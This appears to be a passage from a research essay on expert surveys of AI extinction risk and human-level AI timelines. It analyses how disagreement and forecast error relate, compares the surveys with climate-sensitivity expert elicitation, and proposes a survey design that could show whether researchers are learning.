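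Negative learning, in which new information moves beliefs away from the truth, can occur even as the spread of opinion narrows, because everyone may rely on the same incomplete model. Even a careful scientist who updated on each new result would then be misled.

A second identity shows why convergence can look like progress. Give the outcome x a value of 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. The average squared error of individual answers then splits in the same way as total uncertainty:

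average of (pᵢ−x)² = (p̄−x)² + variance of pᵢ

With the 2023 figures for the basic version, the average squared error is 0.079 if there is no catastrophe. Disagreement accounts for 0.053 of this, so moving everyone to the group's average of 16.2% would remove two thirds of the error without making that average any more accurate. If the catastrophe happens, the average squared error is 0.755, and complete agreement on 16.2% would remove only 7% of it, because most of the error would come from the average being far too low.

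Language models are an extreme example of agreement without any sign of better knowledge. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of estimates from models by 33 developers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. If the models' average was about 10%, disagreement accounts for only about 2% of their total uncertainty, compared with 39% for the researchers in 2023.

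### Earlier dates for human-level AI

Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have changed far more than their estimates of extinction risk. The dates below for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, whose recalculation slightly changed the 2022 result. The 2024 date comes from Portfolio.

| Round | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years after the survey |
|---|---|---|
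| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These dates show how the combined forecast moved, but not whether researchers came to agree. Grace and colleagues warn that the band on the 2023 chart is narrower because the sample was larger. Individual answers from that year were still very far apart. In Tom Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts, people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 20 years, but 15% said 7 years or less and 15% said 50 years or more. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but 15% of respondents said 4% or less and 15% said 75% or more.

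Respondents may not realise how wide the range is. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

It is also uncertain whether the earlier dates reflect learning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers updated on real progress or followed an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit cannot explain the first two rounds, when the forecast was 45 and then 38 years away, but the 2023 and 2024 forecasts, at 24 and 18 years, fall within that range. A survey in December 2026 would give 2044 if researchers are simply repeating "18 years", 2042 if their beliefs have not changed since 2024, and a year before 2042 if they have continued to see progress as faster than expected.

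Forecasts for specific tasks give some support to the idea that researchers were responding to progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year. The expected date for HLMI moved far more, by 13 years, but most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had little room to move.

Whether a 13-year change is large depends on how unsure people were before. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a Bayesian forecasts a quantity, the expected squared change in the forecast equals the expected fall in its variance. A 13-year change, whose square is 169, would be unremarkable for someone whose beliefs about the date had a standard deviation of 40 years (a variance of 1,600). For someone with a standard deviation of 10 years, the squared change would exceed the whole initial variance of 100. The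 rule does not apply directly to the published 50% dates, which come from an average of many people's curves, but it shows why a series of dates, without the spread of each person's beliefs, is little evidence of how rationally people updated.

If researchers learned in 2023 that AI was advancing faster, this did not noticeably change how dangerous they thought it was. The mean answer to the basic extinction question rose by only half a point, while the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel later gave a higher risk for rapid progress than for slow progress, so one might have expected earlier dates to raise the estimates. The AI Impacts respondents may see less of a connection between speed and danger, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

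### Experts on climate sensitivity

Climate science has a longer record of experts answering similar questions. One concerns climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Granger Morgan and David Keith questioned 16 leading American climate scientists about it for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), and Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists for a similar study in 2010. Both teams asked each expert for a range of values with probabilities.

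After 15 years of research, climate scientists still disagreed. In the 2010 study, ten of the 14 scientists put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at more than 17%. Assuming the same moderate increase in the forces that heat the planet, their median forecasts of warming between 2000 and 2050 ran from 0.8°C to 1.8°C, and the middle halves of some experts' ranges did not overlap. Most of the scientists expected the next 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly. Morgan and Keith had concluded in 1995 that a dramatic reduction was unlikely within a few decades.

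The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, estimated in 2007 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually cause a likely warming of 2 to 4.5°C. It widened the range to 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 because new evidence had made lower values harder to rule out, and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021 after later evidence counted against those values. The wider range in 2013 therefore did not mean that the science was going backwards.

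A lack of convergence among AI researchers over eight years is therefore poor evidence that they have learned nothing. But climate scientists can compare their models with measured temperatures, while AI researchers have no past extinction, even a partial one, to check their estimates against. Climate experts are also asked for a range of values, which makes it easier to tell whether two of them disagree or are both unsure. When two AI researchers answer 10% and 20%, those single figures don't show whether both are close to changing their minds or both are firmly committed to their estimates.

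### A survey design that could detect learning

A better study would start by asking every respondent the same question in every round. The question should name a calendar year, such as 2100. Some of AI Impacts' questions about HLMI ask about a date a set number of years after the survey, so the year changes with each round, as Adamczewski points out in his analysis for AI Impacts. The study should ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment separately. A random part of the sample could still receive the old basic version, so that the results can be compared with earlier ones.

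Using one main version would also make the spread easier to measure. If answers are distributed as in the invented sample, two rounds of 1,500 people each would reveal a change in the standard deviation of about 1.4 points or more. With 149 people in each round, as on the basic version in 2022, a change would have to be about 4.3 points or more to show up.

The study should combine a panel with a fresh sample in each round, to separate changes of mind from the arrival of newcomers with different views. A panel also needs fewer people. If the correlation between a person's answers in two rounds is 0.7, a panel of 500 measures a change in the mean as precisely as two separate samples of about 1,670 each. Organisers should ask a random group of panel members the same question again after two weeks, when little will have happened in AI. The differences between their answers would show how much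 of the movement between rounds is noise.

Respondents need a way to enter very small probabilities, such as a choice between a percentage and "1 in X". Since the format can change the answers, organisers should assign it at random in the first round and measure the effect. They should report the quartiles in log-odds as well as in percentage points. Answers of exactly zero do not affect quartiles unless about a quarter of respondents give that answer. Anyone who reports a standard deviation in log-odds should show the result with several different values substituted for zero, since Adamczewski found in the HLMI data that the choice of substitute can change an average in log-odds enormously.

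The 2023 answers are already public, and AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's open code for future rounds. A panel would also have to give each person an anonymous ID that stays the same across rounds. Other researchers could then calculate how much each person's answers changed and check whether any narrowing came from people with extreme views dropping out.

Finally, the same people should forecast events that will be decided within a year or two. A question that starts at 50% and ends with a definite outcome has an expected movement of 0.25, so 12 such questions give a Bayesian forecaster an expected movement of 3. A forecast on the extinction question would have to change by 5 points 1,200 times to produce the same movement.

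The choice of these questions matters more than their number. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The result will show who forecasts AI progress well, but it can hardly favour one group's typical view over the other's. The superforecasters' median date for AI managing eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, and the experts' was 2030, so the superforecasters expected faster progress even though they saw a lower risk of catastrophe. Questions about speed alone are unlikely to explain why people disagree about extinction.

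Cruxes like those in the adversarial collaboration are better candidates, provided that people with high and low estimates of extinction expect different answers. Organisers should record in advance how participants expect to change their estimates, then ask for new estimates once the answer is known. If participants update as they predicted, and those with the best records on such questions also move closer to one another, that would be a reason to think the narrowing came from learning.
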